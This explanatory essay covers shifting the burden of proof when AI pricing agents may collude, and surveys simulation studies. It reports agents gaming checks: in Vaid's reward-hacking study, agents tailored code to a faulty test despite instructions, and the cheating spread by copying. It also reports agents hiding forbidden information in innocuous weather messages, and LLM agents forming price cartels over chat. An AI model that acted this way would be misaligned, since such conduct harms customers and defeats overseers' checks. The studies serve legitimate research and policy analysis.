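# Shifting the burden of proof when an AI agent's intent cannot be observed

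## Who has to prove what, and why an AI agent's intent is hard to prove

The burden of proof determines which side in a legal dispute must establish a contested fact, and that side loses if the fact can't be established. In most lawsuits, the burden falls on the party who brings the complaint. Shifting it means making the other side disprove the fact, or at least bring evidence against it. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal for an operator and choose many of the steps themselves, give lawmakers a new reason to consider such a shift. When several agents cause harm in parallel, their operators' liability may depend on whether they acted together, and outsiders often cannot tell. Courts and legislators have addressed this problem most fully in price-fixing.

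### Two sellers, two agents and a rising price

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) imagines two online sellers, for example booksellers with the same stock, who compete hard on price. Each seller's manager hands pricing to a learning algorithm, a program that tries out pricing rules to find the most profitable one. Neither manager knows about the other's program or understands how their own works. Profits dip a little at first, but then prices and profits rise, and both managers keep the software. If customers sue and nobody finds a message between the two firms, the customers have little more than a chart of prices, which is consistent with at least four explanations.

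One possibility is independent optimization, in which each agent pursues its own operator's goal with no understanding between the agents. A price above cost does not rule this out, because a firm may have enough market power to charge that price on its own.

Another explanation is a common cause that pushes both agents the same way. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives the example of petrol stations that raise prices by the same amount at the same time because crude oil has become more expensive. With AI agents, the common cause can also be in the software, since two firms may use the same model or vendor, or models with much the same training data. In a 2017 note quoted by Harrington, the US Department of Justice said that competitors who unknowingly buy identical pricing software may end up with aligned prices "even though they have reached no agreement". Experiments do little to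 isolate this effect because most pit identical or nearly identical agents against each other, as Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*.

In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices above the competitive level by watching and responding to each other, without an agreement. Harrington defines collusion by the strategy that sustains it, in which each firm rewards its rival for keeping prices high and punishes it for cutting them. In his example, each seller earns 2 if both price low and 4 if both price high. If only one prices low, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. If each seller responds to any cut by pricing low permanently, a seller that undercuts earns 6 instead of 4 once, then 2 instead of 4 in every later period. It gains nothing by undercutting as long as it values each period's profit at least half as much as the previous period's.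 The sellers don't need to communicate to sustain this. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which simulated pricing agents built on large language models reached high prices without any human plan to collude.

Tacit collusion is hard to tell from competition, because a firm that answers a rival's price cut with its own may be punishing the rival or just competing. Dorner (2021) argues in *Algorithmic collusion* that only punishment that costs the punisher money is strong evidence of an attempt to collude, and that some tacit collusion may survive without it.

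The last explanation is express coordination, where the firms communicate and reach a common plan, and the agents carry it out. In *AI and collusion* (2026), the CMA, the UK's competition regulator, describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and used pricing software to implement the agreement. Firms can also coordinate through a shared vendor, if it takes confidential data from each firm and returns price recommendations to both. So two sellers' use of one vendor may be an innocent common cause or the means of coordination, depending on what data the vendor pools and what its customers know about that.

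### Three hidden facts behind the word "intent"

People who ask whether the agents "meant" to raise prices are usually asking about three separate facts, each of which needs its own evidence.

Emails, instructions to the agent, purchase decisions and testimony are evidence of what the firm wanted, much as they would be if a human set the prices. Harrington's two managers wanted profit and did not foresee collusion. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech, Glad, the Justice Department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, said that intent lies in the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it. In his view, it depends on what a person knew and what they did with that knowledge, regardless of who wrote the code. By that standard, a manager who learns that a rival feeds confidential prices into the same model, and keeps following its recommendations, is in a much worse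 position than one who bought the software without knowing this.

Why the agent kept its price up is a separate question. Its costs may have risen, or it may have learned that its rival punishes price cuts. Harrington is fairly optimistic about finding out, because a program's pricing rule can in principle be inspected, unlike a strategy in a manager's head. He concedes that reading the code will not reveal the rule in the most relevant learning algorithms, so investigators would have to feed in data and observe the resulting prices.

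Even with a complete account of the rule, it would be unclear whether a program can have the "meeting of minds" that American courts look for. Harrington draws on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. If programs only follow rules, they do not understand that they are restraining competition, and without understanding there is no mutual understanding. The argument has many critics, but Harrington adds that *mutual* understanding would also require each agent to grasp that the other prices high because it expects the same in return. He doubts that a court would accept that software can do this. Some lawyers argue instead that the firm is responsible because its programmers could have built in compliance with the law. Harrington answers that compliance, as courts define it, would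 only stop the agents from exchanging messages. They could still coordinate through their prices, which is lawful when humans do it.

The remaining fact to prove is whether any information passed between the parties, directly or through a vendor. Failing to find a message is weaker evidence that none was sent than it may seem. The CMA cites experiments by Motwani and colleagues in which AI agents ordered not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocuous message about the weather. But software leaves more traces than a face-to-face conversation. Glad expects more records to become available, since every query to a pricing model leaves a log and every change of settings leaves a timestamp. He was speaking as a prosecutor with powers to obtain such records. A private claimant would find this harder, because the logs, if anyone kept them, belong to the defendants or their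 vendor.

A firm's intent can differ from what its pricing agent does. A manager may hope for cartel prices while the agent only follows costs, and two agents may settle into punishing each other's price cuts although neither firm wanted that.

### How a civil suit divides the work

A US federal civil suit starts with a complaint, in which the claimant sets out what happened and what the court should do about it. The defendant can immediately ask the judge to dismiss it. The pleading standard is what a complaint must allege to survive that request. Claimants have to meet it before they have seen any of the defendant's internal records, so the bookseller's customers would have to write their complaint without any logs.

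If the case survives, it moves to discovery, in which the parties exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, on the ground that no factual dispute needs a trial and the law clearly favours that side. At trial, once the claimant's last witness has finished, the defendant can ask for a directed verdict on the ground that the claimant has failed to prove something essential. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial. A rule about pleading or discovery may therefore decide more disputes than a rule about verdicts.

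*Section 6 Persuasion and Production* (2011), part of a legal handbook, distinguishes two duties covered by the term "burden of proof". The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence on a point for the judge or jury to consider it. A party who fails to do this loses at summary judgment or by directed verdict. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides the facts, and the party who has it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Both burdens normally start with the claimant. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, a 2005 special education case, the U.S. Supreme Court placed the burden of persuasion on the party seeking relief and noted that it typically lies there. The usual justification, given in *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume*, is that whoever sues disturbs the existing order and should bear the consequences of failing to prove the case.

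Most civil cases require proof by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that a claim is more likely true than not. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has taken the position in recent court filings that this standard applies to every element of a civil antitrust claim. The standard is modest, but it is harder to meet when there are four competing explanations. Suppose a judge thinks express coordination is 40 per cent likely and each of the other three explanations is 20 per cent likely. If the customers must prove express coordination, they lose even though it is the most likely explanation, because its probability is below 50 per cent.

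"Clear and convincing" evidence is a stricter standard than preponderance but less strict than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, according to the Federalist Society's summary of *Addington v. Texas*. That Supreme Court case was about committing a person to a mental hospital against their will.

A rebuttable presumption is a rule that once a party proves one fact, the court must treat another as true unless the opponent shows otherwise. In the standard example, a sender who proves that they properly addressed and posted a letter triggers the presumption that it arrived. An inference is weaker because it allows the court to draw the conclusion but does not require it to.

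Presumptions differ in strength. Federal *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* requires the opponent to produce evidence in rebuttal but leaves the burden of persuasion with the party that had it originally, unless a federal statute or another evidence rule provides otherwise. North Dakota courts apply a stronger version, under which the opponent must prove that the presumed fact is untrue. Suppose the customers prove a trigger, the law presumes an agreement, and the sellers call an economist who blames rising costs. If the judge finds the evidence evenly balanced, the sellers win under the federal rule and lose under North Dakota's.

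### What section 1 requires: an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against price-fixing, outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It does not mention high prices, and courts read these words as requiring an agreement. Judge Richard Posner, quoted by Harrington, wrote that section 1 does not oblige sellers to compete and that "it just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete".

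The legal difference between tacit and express collusion follows from this. Both can raise prices by the same amount and hurt customers equally. In Harrington's account, communication leads to collusion, which leads to high prices, and only the communication is illegal. The US government has accepted that tacit collusion without such communication is legal. It explained in the FTC's *Mini Roundtable on Oligopoly* (1999) that when a market has few sellers, each hesitates to cut prices because it expects rivals to match the cut, so vigorous price competition can disappear without any illegal agreement. Judge Stephen Breyer thought such pricing undesirable but saw no workable remedy, since a court can hardly order a firm to set prices without regard to how its competitors will react.

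An agreement does not have to be written or even spoken. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Elements Of The Offense*, an archived manual for prosecutors, it requires only some form of mutual understanding to combine for an unlawful purpose, and the plan does not have to succeed. The department has also argued that exchanging information can violate section 1 without an agreement to fix prices, if the exchange is likely to harm competition, according to Arnold & Porter. That argument is important for firms that share a pricing vendor.

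Harrington concluded in 2019 that firms whose agents learn to collude from ordinary market data, with no other communication, do not violate section 1. Glad's speech is tougher in tone but does not contradict him on that case, because in its main example two competitors feed nonpublic data into the same model and so pass information to each other through it.

European law is worded more broadly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and also "concerted practices", which the treaty does not define. The EU courts apply the term to firms that knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching an actual agreement. UK law uses the same two terms. The broader wording makes it easier to act against loose contacts and indirect exchanges of information, but it does not make every parallel price rise unlawful. In a market investigation,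 the CMA may also be able to remedy the effects of coordination without establishing whether the firms had any understanding at all.

### Where the burden can move

A legislature that wants to help claimants like the bookseller's customers can intervene at several stages, and the effect varies considerably by stage.

| Stage | What the customers ordinarily face | What a rule can change |
|---|---|---|
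| Complaint | They must meet the pleading standard without access to internal records | Let a complaint proceed on fewer alleged facts |
| Discovery | They get only the records that the firms and the vendor kept | Require operators to keep and disclose logs, and allow an adverse inference (that missing records would have hurt the party who should have kept them) |
| Summary judgment or directed verdict | They must produce evidence of an agreement | Presume an agreement once they prove a trigger, so that the sellers must produce evidence against it |
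| Verdict | They must persuade the court that there was an agreement | Make the sellers persuade the court that there was none |

Criminal cases leave much less room for presuming intent. A violation of section 1 is also a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison and, for a company, a fine of up to $100 million. The prosecution must prove general intent, which means that the accused meant to do what they did, even if they did not know it was illegal. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), wallboard manufacturers had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering to particular customers. The trial judge told the jury that if the calls had the effect of fixing or stabilizing prices, the law presumed that the companies had intended that result. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this instruction because the jury must decide from the evidence whether the companies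 had the required intent, and a legal presumption based on an effect on prices cannot replace that decision. The Court did not change the civil rule, under which either an unlawful purpose or an anticompetitive effect is enough for liability, although a civil claimant under section 1 must still prove the agreement. A legislature drafting a presumption for pricing agents therefore has good reason to confine it to civil cases.

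## Testing whether behaviour alone reveals coordination

Economists can test how much rising prices prove by building a simulated market, where they know every cost, write every instruction and control whether the agents can exchange messages. A court has none of these advantages, so if economists cannot tell from prices and profits why prices rose in the simulation, a court is unlikely to be able to do so in a lawsuit.

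### The pricing game

Most of the experiments use a repeated version of what economists call Bertrand competition. Two firms sell similar products. In each period both set a price at the same time, customers choose, and each firm sees both prices as well as its own sales and profit. Then the next period begins. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, uses a standard form of the game in which each unit costs $1 to make. Sales follow this formula:

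units sold by firm 1 = 100 × A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1), where A = e^(4 × (2 − price))

A₁ and A₂ measure how attractive each firm's offer is. The 2 stands for product quality, and the 4 sets how strongly customers react to price. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying from neither firm, so total sales fall when both firms raise their prices.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price, or Bertrand-Nash equilibrium, is $1.473. At that price, neither firm can earn more by changing its own price while the other stays put. It lies above cost because the products are not identical, and each firm sells 47.14 units and earns $22.30 per period. A cartel that chose both prices to maximize joint profit would charge $1.925, and each firm would sell 36.49 units and earn $33.75. But each firm would be tempted to cheat, because by the same formula, a firm that dropped its price to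 $1.66 while its rival stayed at $1.925 would earn about $41 in that period and reduce the rival's profit to about $20.

Profit gain is a scale that places the agents' actual profit between these benchmarks:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In one experiment the agents earned $27.36 on average. Their profit gain was (27.36 − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30) = 5.06 / 11.45 = 0.442, so they captured about 44 per cent of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel. Profit gain can understate the harm to customers, because a firm that charges more than the cartel price loses so many sales that its profit gain falls, even though its customers pay more.

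### What changes when the instructions change

The agents in that experiment were two copies of a small version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that reasons in writing before it answers. They played for 300 periods, starting from prices within five cents of the competitive level, and could not message each other. The researchers ran the game 20 times with each of several opening instructions.

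| Instruction | Average price | Profit gain, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize long-run profit | $1.669 | 0.442 ± 0.136 |
| The same, with a hint that cooperating with the competitor pays | $1.660 | 0.323 ± 0.113 |
| The same, with an explicit request to collude | $1.782 | 0.611 ± 0.095 |
| The same, with a request to avoid collusion | $1.900 | 0.188 ± 0.283 |

The agents raised prices well above the competitive level even when their instructions did not mention collusion. The explicit request to collude increased the profit gain by 38 per cent, but the two confidence intervals overlap. The milder hint, if anything, reduced the gain. Someone who saw the profits from a single run would struggle to tell which of these instructions the firms had given.

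Judged by profit gain, the request to avoid collusion seems to have worked, since the figure fell from 0.442 to 0.188. But the average price rose to $1.900, almost the cartel price. If both agents had charged $1.90 throughout, each would have earned about $33.70 per period, for a profit gain close to 1. They earned $24.44, so their prices must have been scattered, with some high enough to drive customers away. The position paper describes this as less rational pricing that left the firms and their customers worse off. A regulator might clear these agents or accuse them of running a cartel, depending on whether it looked only at profits or only at prices.

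A more capable model followed the instruction better. Two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a profit gain of 0.202 when told to maximize profit. Asking them to avoid collusion reduced it to 0.000, at an average price of $1.474. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports an even stronger response from GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Two agents with long time horizons priced 57 per cent above the competitive level, but when told to avoid collusion they priced 29 per cent below it, close to cost. An instruction against collusion is therefore useful evidence of what a firm wanted, but its effect on prices depends on the model.

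### From Q-learning to language models

The game became the standard test after *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used it to study Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table estimating how much each possible price will earn in the long run, given the current situation, and corrects the estimates by trial and error. Each program chose from 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, which makes 225 situations. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival for one period, the rival also cut its price, and both prices then climbed back. The researchers interpreted this as a punishment followed by a gradual return to cooperation. They found the same behaviour when costs or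 demand differed between firms and when they changed the number of firms.

Sceptics pointed out that Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, so real sellers are unlikely to use it. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) avoided this problem by using GPT-4, which needs no further training to set prices. Each agent saw data from the last 100 periods and notes it had written for itself. The researchers tested two instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 periods. Both told the agent to maximize long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. The first repeated the importance of profit, while the second added that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both instructions and were substantially higher with the first.

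To look for the mechanism, Fish and colleagues then returned to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Its price rose by about 5 per cent of the cartel's markup over cost, so concern about price wars was part of the cause. The agents also tended to follow each other's prices. When a rival's price was $1 lower, an agent's price in the next period was about 10 cents lower under the first instruction and about 2 cents lower under the second. This is consistent with punishing price cuts, but also with ordinary competition. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the high prices persist with GPT-5.2.

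### Whether a price war is a punishment

Forcing a price cut and observing the rival's response looks like a better test of collusion than the price level alone. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined what this test establishes in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026). They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same game and then switched the learning off. The high prices replicated, settling on average about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the cartel price. The apparent punishment also replicated. After a forced cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs later returned to their earlier pattern.

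But when the researchers forced one program to raise its price to the cartel level, the rival responded with the same kind of price drop in 960 pairs. Responding to any departure from the usual price could in theory support collusion, but it is an odd way to discourage undercutting. In 914 pairs, the programs would also have returned to the same pattern from any starting prices, so their return after a price cut does little to show why they returned.

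The researchers also calculated the most profitable way to depart from each partner's expected play. This departure would have raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average, even though the one-period price cut used in the original test lost money in 92 per cent of pairs and so seemed to confirm that punishment worked. On this account, high prices survived because the programs never tried the profitable alternative, not because a threat deterred them. The programs had learned a routine that worked only with the partner they trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs, the average price fell most of the way back to the competitive level.

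Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, finds more evidence of real punishment. In 36 per cent of his simulations, the programs learned responses that made it unprofitable to depart from the high price for one period, so each firm's high price was the best reply to the other's. Where punishment did not support the high prices, a firm could typically gain only hundredths of a per cent by departing. The two results are hard to compare because a departure that fails over one period may succeed if the firm plans several moves ahead. The disagreement matters more to a court than which side is right, because experts with complete access to the programs still dispute whether the price drops are punishments, and an expert who has only market prices knows far less.

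High prices can arise even between programs that don't take each other's prices into account. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple learning method called UCB, which favours options that have earned high profits or that it has rarely tried. When two UCB programs competed, their prices stayed near the highest level allowed, at 0.93 on a scale from cost (0) to that ceiling (1). Because each program learned only from its own profit, these high prices were not tacit collusion.

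### How much depends on the set-up

UCB was an exception in those experiments. Bichler and colleagues studied a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller takes every customer. They paired seven standard learning programs in all 28 possible ways, including each program with itself, and ran the markets for ten million periods. Prices ended near the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB and in five of the seven with it.

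Language-model agents could avoid that outcome, depending on how the researchers deployed them. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high when they faced agents of the same kind. Agents that received a summary of past results and set a range of prices for the next 25 periods moved towards the competitive level. A firm could therefore get quite different prices from the same underlying model by deploying it differently.

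Differences between the sellers also affect prices. In the main experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two patient DeepSeek agents priced 22 per cent above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10 per cent when one agent mainly pursued immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less access to the rival's past prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one learned to follow the larger one.

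The effect of adding sellers is less settled. Prices in the same study were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, but only 11 per cent above it with four and 3 per cent with five. In the position paper's experiments, by contrast, adding a third agent reduced the profit gain from 0.442 to 0.154. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models and found that at least one of them kept prices above the competitive level with both two and three sellers.

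These differences affect what an investigator should infer from a high price. Two similar agents that can see all of each other's prices may reach a high price on their own. Five dissimilar sellers are less likely to, so if their prices stay high for a long time, the investigator has more reason to look for a shared cost, a shared vendor or an agreement.

### How agents come to misbehave alike without a plan

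Agents can also behave alike because one copies another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in programming, where "reward hacking" means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six advanced models, and recorded the design and predictions of each before running it.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent was told not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

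When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that showed what teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Some of the parallel cheating had a different cause. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33 per cent of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given this sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence. The sentence was a common cause of similar misconduct in agents that had seen nothing of each other's work.

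Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far copying could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours but was not told whether the check had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where honest agents gave no warning, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

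Agents did not need encouragement to cheat. In a separate experiment, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheater also recommended the method in the team chat, the number was 53. An investigator who found that message might take it for the start of a conspiracy, although it had no measurable effect. A warning from an honest agent reduced the number to 18.

Copying was also not inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a cheat that had been accepted. The choice of model can therefore greatly affect whether misconduct spreads, and the operator usually makes that choice.

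The parallel with pricing has limits. Vaid's agents were teammates with a shared file, whereas sellers are rivals. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. And the agents' instructions clearly forbade cheating, while matching a competitor's price is normally lawful. But online sellers can often see each other's prices, and an agent that sees a rival charge more and keep its customers could copy the price for the same reason that Vaid's agents copied accepted code. The two firms' prices would then rise together even though each agent had acted alone.

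### Are laboratory markets too simple?

All these experiments leave out much of what happens in a real market, such as changing costs, new competitors and unpredictable demand. Dorner raised this objection in 2021, before the experiments with language models. He argued that simple simulations let researchers use simple algorithms that avoid the problems of real applications, and that those problems could make collusion especially hard to learn. He thought it was probably too early to change competition law to address self-learning programs.

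Part of the problem was how slowly pricing programs learned to collude. Frick finds that they can converge on collusion within 50,000 periods, which would take about 35 days if they changed prices every minute but 137 years if they did so once a day. Slow learning is less of an obstacle for language models, since GPT-4 agents reached high prices in at most 300 periods.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* offers several replies to the wider objection. One is that critics could dismiss any simulation this way, and that real markets offer no direct alternative because nobody knows the true demand formula needed to calculate competitive and cartel profits. This is a fair defence of using simulations, but it also means that an investigator cannot simply calculate a profit gain for two real booksellers.

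Another reply is that simplicity may make collusion harder. Real markets often have a stable group of competitors, regular seasons and persistent patterns of demand, all of which help human cartels. The position paper also tested unpredictable demand. Random variation of 15, 35 and 50 per cent produced profit gains of 0.483, 0.453 and 0.461, all close to the original 0.442. This is good evidence about one complication, but it does not establish that complications in general help collusion. The experiments with more sellers, unequal data and different time horizons suggest that several complications hurt it.

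Evidence from actual markets is still limited, but it indicates that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. The most informative study, by Assad and colleagues, examined German petrol stations. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, it found that algorithmic pricing increased margins only when all local competitors adopted it. If the software merely helped each station judge demand better, one would expect a station to benefit even when its rivals did not use it. The pattern fits tacit collusion better, although it would also fit an agreement among the stations or the effects of a shared supplier.

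Fish and colleagues cite a finding by Adams and colleagues that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is weaker evidence of coordination, because each firm could have achieved the same result by pricing better on its own, and firms with growing markups may be more likely to buy the software. Use of the technology is spreading. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, and *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a market survey which found that 27 per cent of repricing software vendors describe their algorithms as self-learning.

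### What prices can and cannot separate

If the booksellers' customers prove that prices rose by 20 per cent while costs and demand stayed flat, they have shown probable harm and ruled out the most common innocent explanation for a parallel increase. If they can also estimate the competitive price, they can show that the firms are charging more than that. But the same prices could come from two programs that never learned to undercut each other, two that punish price cuts, or two that carry out their owners' agreement.

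Researchers made progress on this question by changing one thing at a time. They forced a price up as well as down, replaced one agent's partner with a stranger, or rewrote an instruction. Ordinary price records seldom contain such isolated changes, though a new seller's arrival or one firm's switch to different software may come close. Someone with access to the agents could run the tests directly. This is the idea behind the position paper's proposal to certify pricing agents and behind audits that measure regret (how much more an agent could have earned, given what its rivals did). These methods can reveal more about how an agent responds to its rivals, but not whether the owners agreed on the plan beforehand.

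To establish coordination, an investigator needs evidence of what the parties communicated to each other. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction in which agents whose only goal was to maximize profit could use a chat channel. Models from every major developer used it to form cartels. In one message, an agent proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut. Investigators who saw only the prices could have disagreed about how the sellers arrived at that figure, but the message recorded a proposal to fix it.

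## Deciding whether to move the burden of proof or change the offence

Investigators may find a message like the one in that auction, or they may find none because the agents reached high prices without communicating. A legislature that wants to help customers has to decide which of these problems it is trying to solve. If firms hid an agreement, their customers lack evidence of it, and moving the burden of proof can help them. If nobody agreed to anything, more evidence would only confirm that the firms did not break the rule against price-fixing, and the legislature would have to decide whether to make their conduct unlawful.

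### A hidden agreement or no agreement

Two hypothetical towns each have two booksellers whose prices have risen by the same amount. In Northtown, the managers met, agreed on a minimum price, built it into their software and deleted their messages. In Southtown, as in Harrington's example, each manager bought a learning program without knowing that the other had one too. Under a hypothetical statute, courts must presume an agreement whenever competitors' prices rise together and their costs do not.

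In Northtown the presumption works as intended. Only the managers know what they did, so it is reasonable to make them account for it. In Southtown the presumption is false, and the managers have little chance of disproving it. They can testify that they never spoke, but the Northtown managers would say the same. They have no record of a conversation that never took place, and they cannot explain a price that neither of them understands. If the statute also gives them the burden of persuasion, they are likely to lose and pay damages for tacit collusion, which section 1 allows. The legislature has then changed the offence while appearing to change only the procedure.

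This matters partly because of the penalties. Courts condemn an agreement to fix prices whatever the firms' reasons, customers can recover three times their losses, and the people involved can go to prison. Those penalties are appropriate for managers who knowingly cheat. A presumption also gives firms poor guidance, since a manager who already avoids talking to rivals learns nothing from it about which software to avoid. Harrington stresses that competition law is mainly meant to deter collusion, and that it will not deter managers who cannot tell when they are breaking it.

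Legislatures sometimes presume things that may be untrue, for reasons that have little to do with finding the truth. The California law at issue in *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989) presumed that a child born to a married woman living with her husband was his, and gave another man no way to disprove it. Blood tests put the probability that another man was the father at about 98 per cent. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law, and its lead opinion treated the presumption as a substantive rule that protected the family. A presumption of agreement would likewise act much like a substantive rule for any firm that could not realistically rebut it.

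The argument is weaker if "agreement" has a broader meaning than courts usually give it. Sethi, in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026), points out that tacit collusion fits the ordinary meaning quite well. Richard Posner compared it to a newspaper advertisement offering $10 for a lost dog. Whoever returns the dog has accepted the offer, and a rival that matches a price increase has arguably done the same. The law professor Donald Turner disagreed with Posner about how courts should treat tacit collusion, but he also thought that firms could agree through their actions. On this view, a court that infers an agreement from deliberate price-following does not invent a fact. But accepting an offer requires knowing about it, and the Southtown managers didn't know there was one.

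A court will not know in advance whether it is dealing with Northtown or Southtown, so the argument does not rule out every presumption, but it does affect what should trigger one. Parallel high prices are a poor trigger because agents can reach them without any contact. A better trigger is proof that each firm fed nonpublic competitor data (information about a rival that the public cannot easily obtain) into a shared pricing system, as in a bill before the US Congress. In that case, at least some information has passed between the firms, and their managers can say what they knew about it.

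### What earlier burden-shifting rules required

Courts have long helped claimants who could not see what went wrong. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's premises onto a man in the street, who did not know what anyone inside had done. The judges held that the fall was itself evidence of negligence and that the dealer had to answer it. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In its usual American form, it requires an accident that ordinarily does not happen without negligence, a cause under the defendant's exclusive control, and no contribution by the victim. Most US states let negligence be inferred from such an accident but leave the burden of persuasion with the victim.

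A high price does not meet the first requirement if the fact in dispute is an agreement, because agents in the pricing experiments often reached high prices without any agreement. Control is also a problem because each operator chooses only its own model, instructions and data, while the market price depends on how its agent interacts with a rival's.

In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the California Supreme Court considered a case with several defendants. Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed and woke up with a pain in his shoulder that developed into paralysis. He had been unconscious, so he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had injured him. The court held that everyone who had controlled his body, or the instruments that might have caused the injury, could be required to explain what they had done. At the retrial, the doctors and nurses testified that they had seen nothing that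 could have caused the injury. The judge found against them anyway, and an appeal court agreed.

Customers facing several opaque agents are in a similar position to Ybarra, but the sellers differ from the defendants in his case. The medical staff were jointly looking after a patient and owed him care, whereas competing sellers are supposed to act separately and have no general duty to keep prices low. At the retrial, a truthful "I don't know" did not protect the doctors and nurses, and it might not protect operators who cannot read their own agents. Holding an operator liable despite that answer is easier to defend if the operator could have found out. A seller can keep logs and run tests on its pricing program, while its customers can do neither, so a burden on the seller gives it a reason to create evidence that would otherwise not exist. That evidence will show more about how the program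 behaves than about whether two managers made a deal.

Discrimination law has a more detailed procedure for uncovering a hidden motive. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), a Black mechanic claimed that his former employer had refused to rehire him because of his race and his civil rights activity. The U.S. Supreme Court set out three steps:

1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied for an open job and was qualified for it, that the employer rejected him, and that it then kept looking for people with his qualifications.
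2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for the rejection.
3. The applicant has a chance to show that this reason is a pretext.

The employer has only a burden of production at the second step, as the Court confirmed in 1981, and the applicant must still persuade the court that discrimination occurred. In a pricing case, customers might show a parallel price increase that costs and demand do not explain, and each seller would then have to give its reason. An employer can ask the person who made the decision, but a seller may only be able to answer that its software recommended the price, which does not explain why the software did so. If a statute accepts that answer, the second step achieves almost nothing. If it requires more, it should specify what a seller can offer instead, such as test results or records of the data the agent received.

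US discrimination law uses the *McDonnell Douglas* steps to look for a concealed intention, but it also defines a separate violation for harm caused without one. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could break the law by using a test that disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had no demonstrated connection to the job, even if it did not intend to discriminate. Competition law could make the same distinction between concealed intent and unintended harm.

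### Banning designs that support collusion

Harrington proposes a new offence that would prohibit certain pricing programs outright and leave the definition of an agreement unchanged. In his example with one low and one high price, the ban would cover any program whose price depends on what the rival last charged. A program could still charge the high price, but it could not reward or punish a competitor. Harrington does not recommend this exact rule for real markets, where a rival's past prices help a firm estimate demand for its own products.

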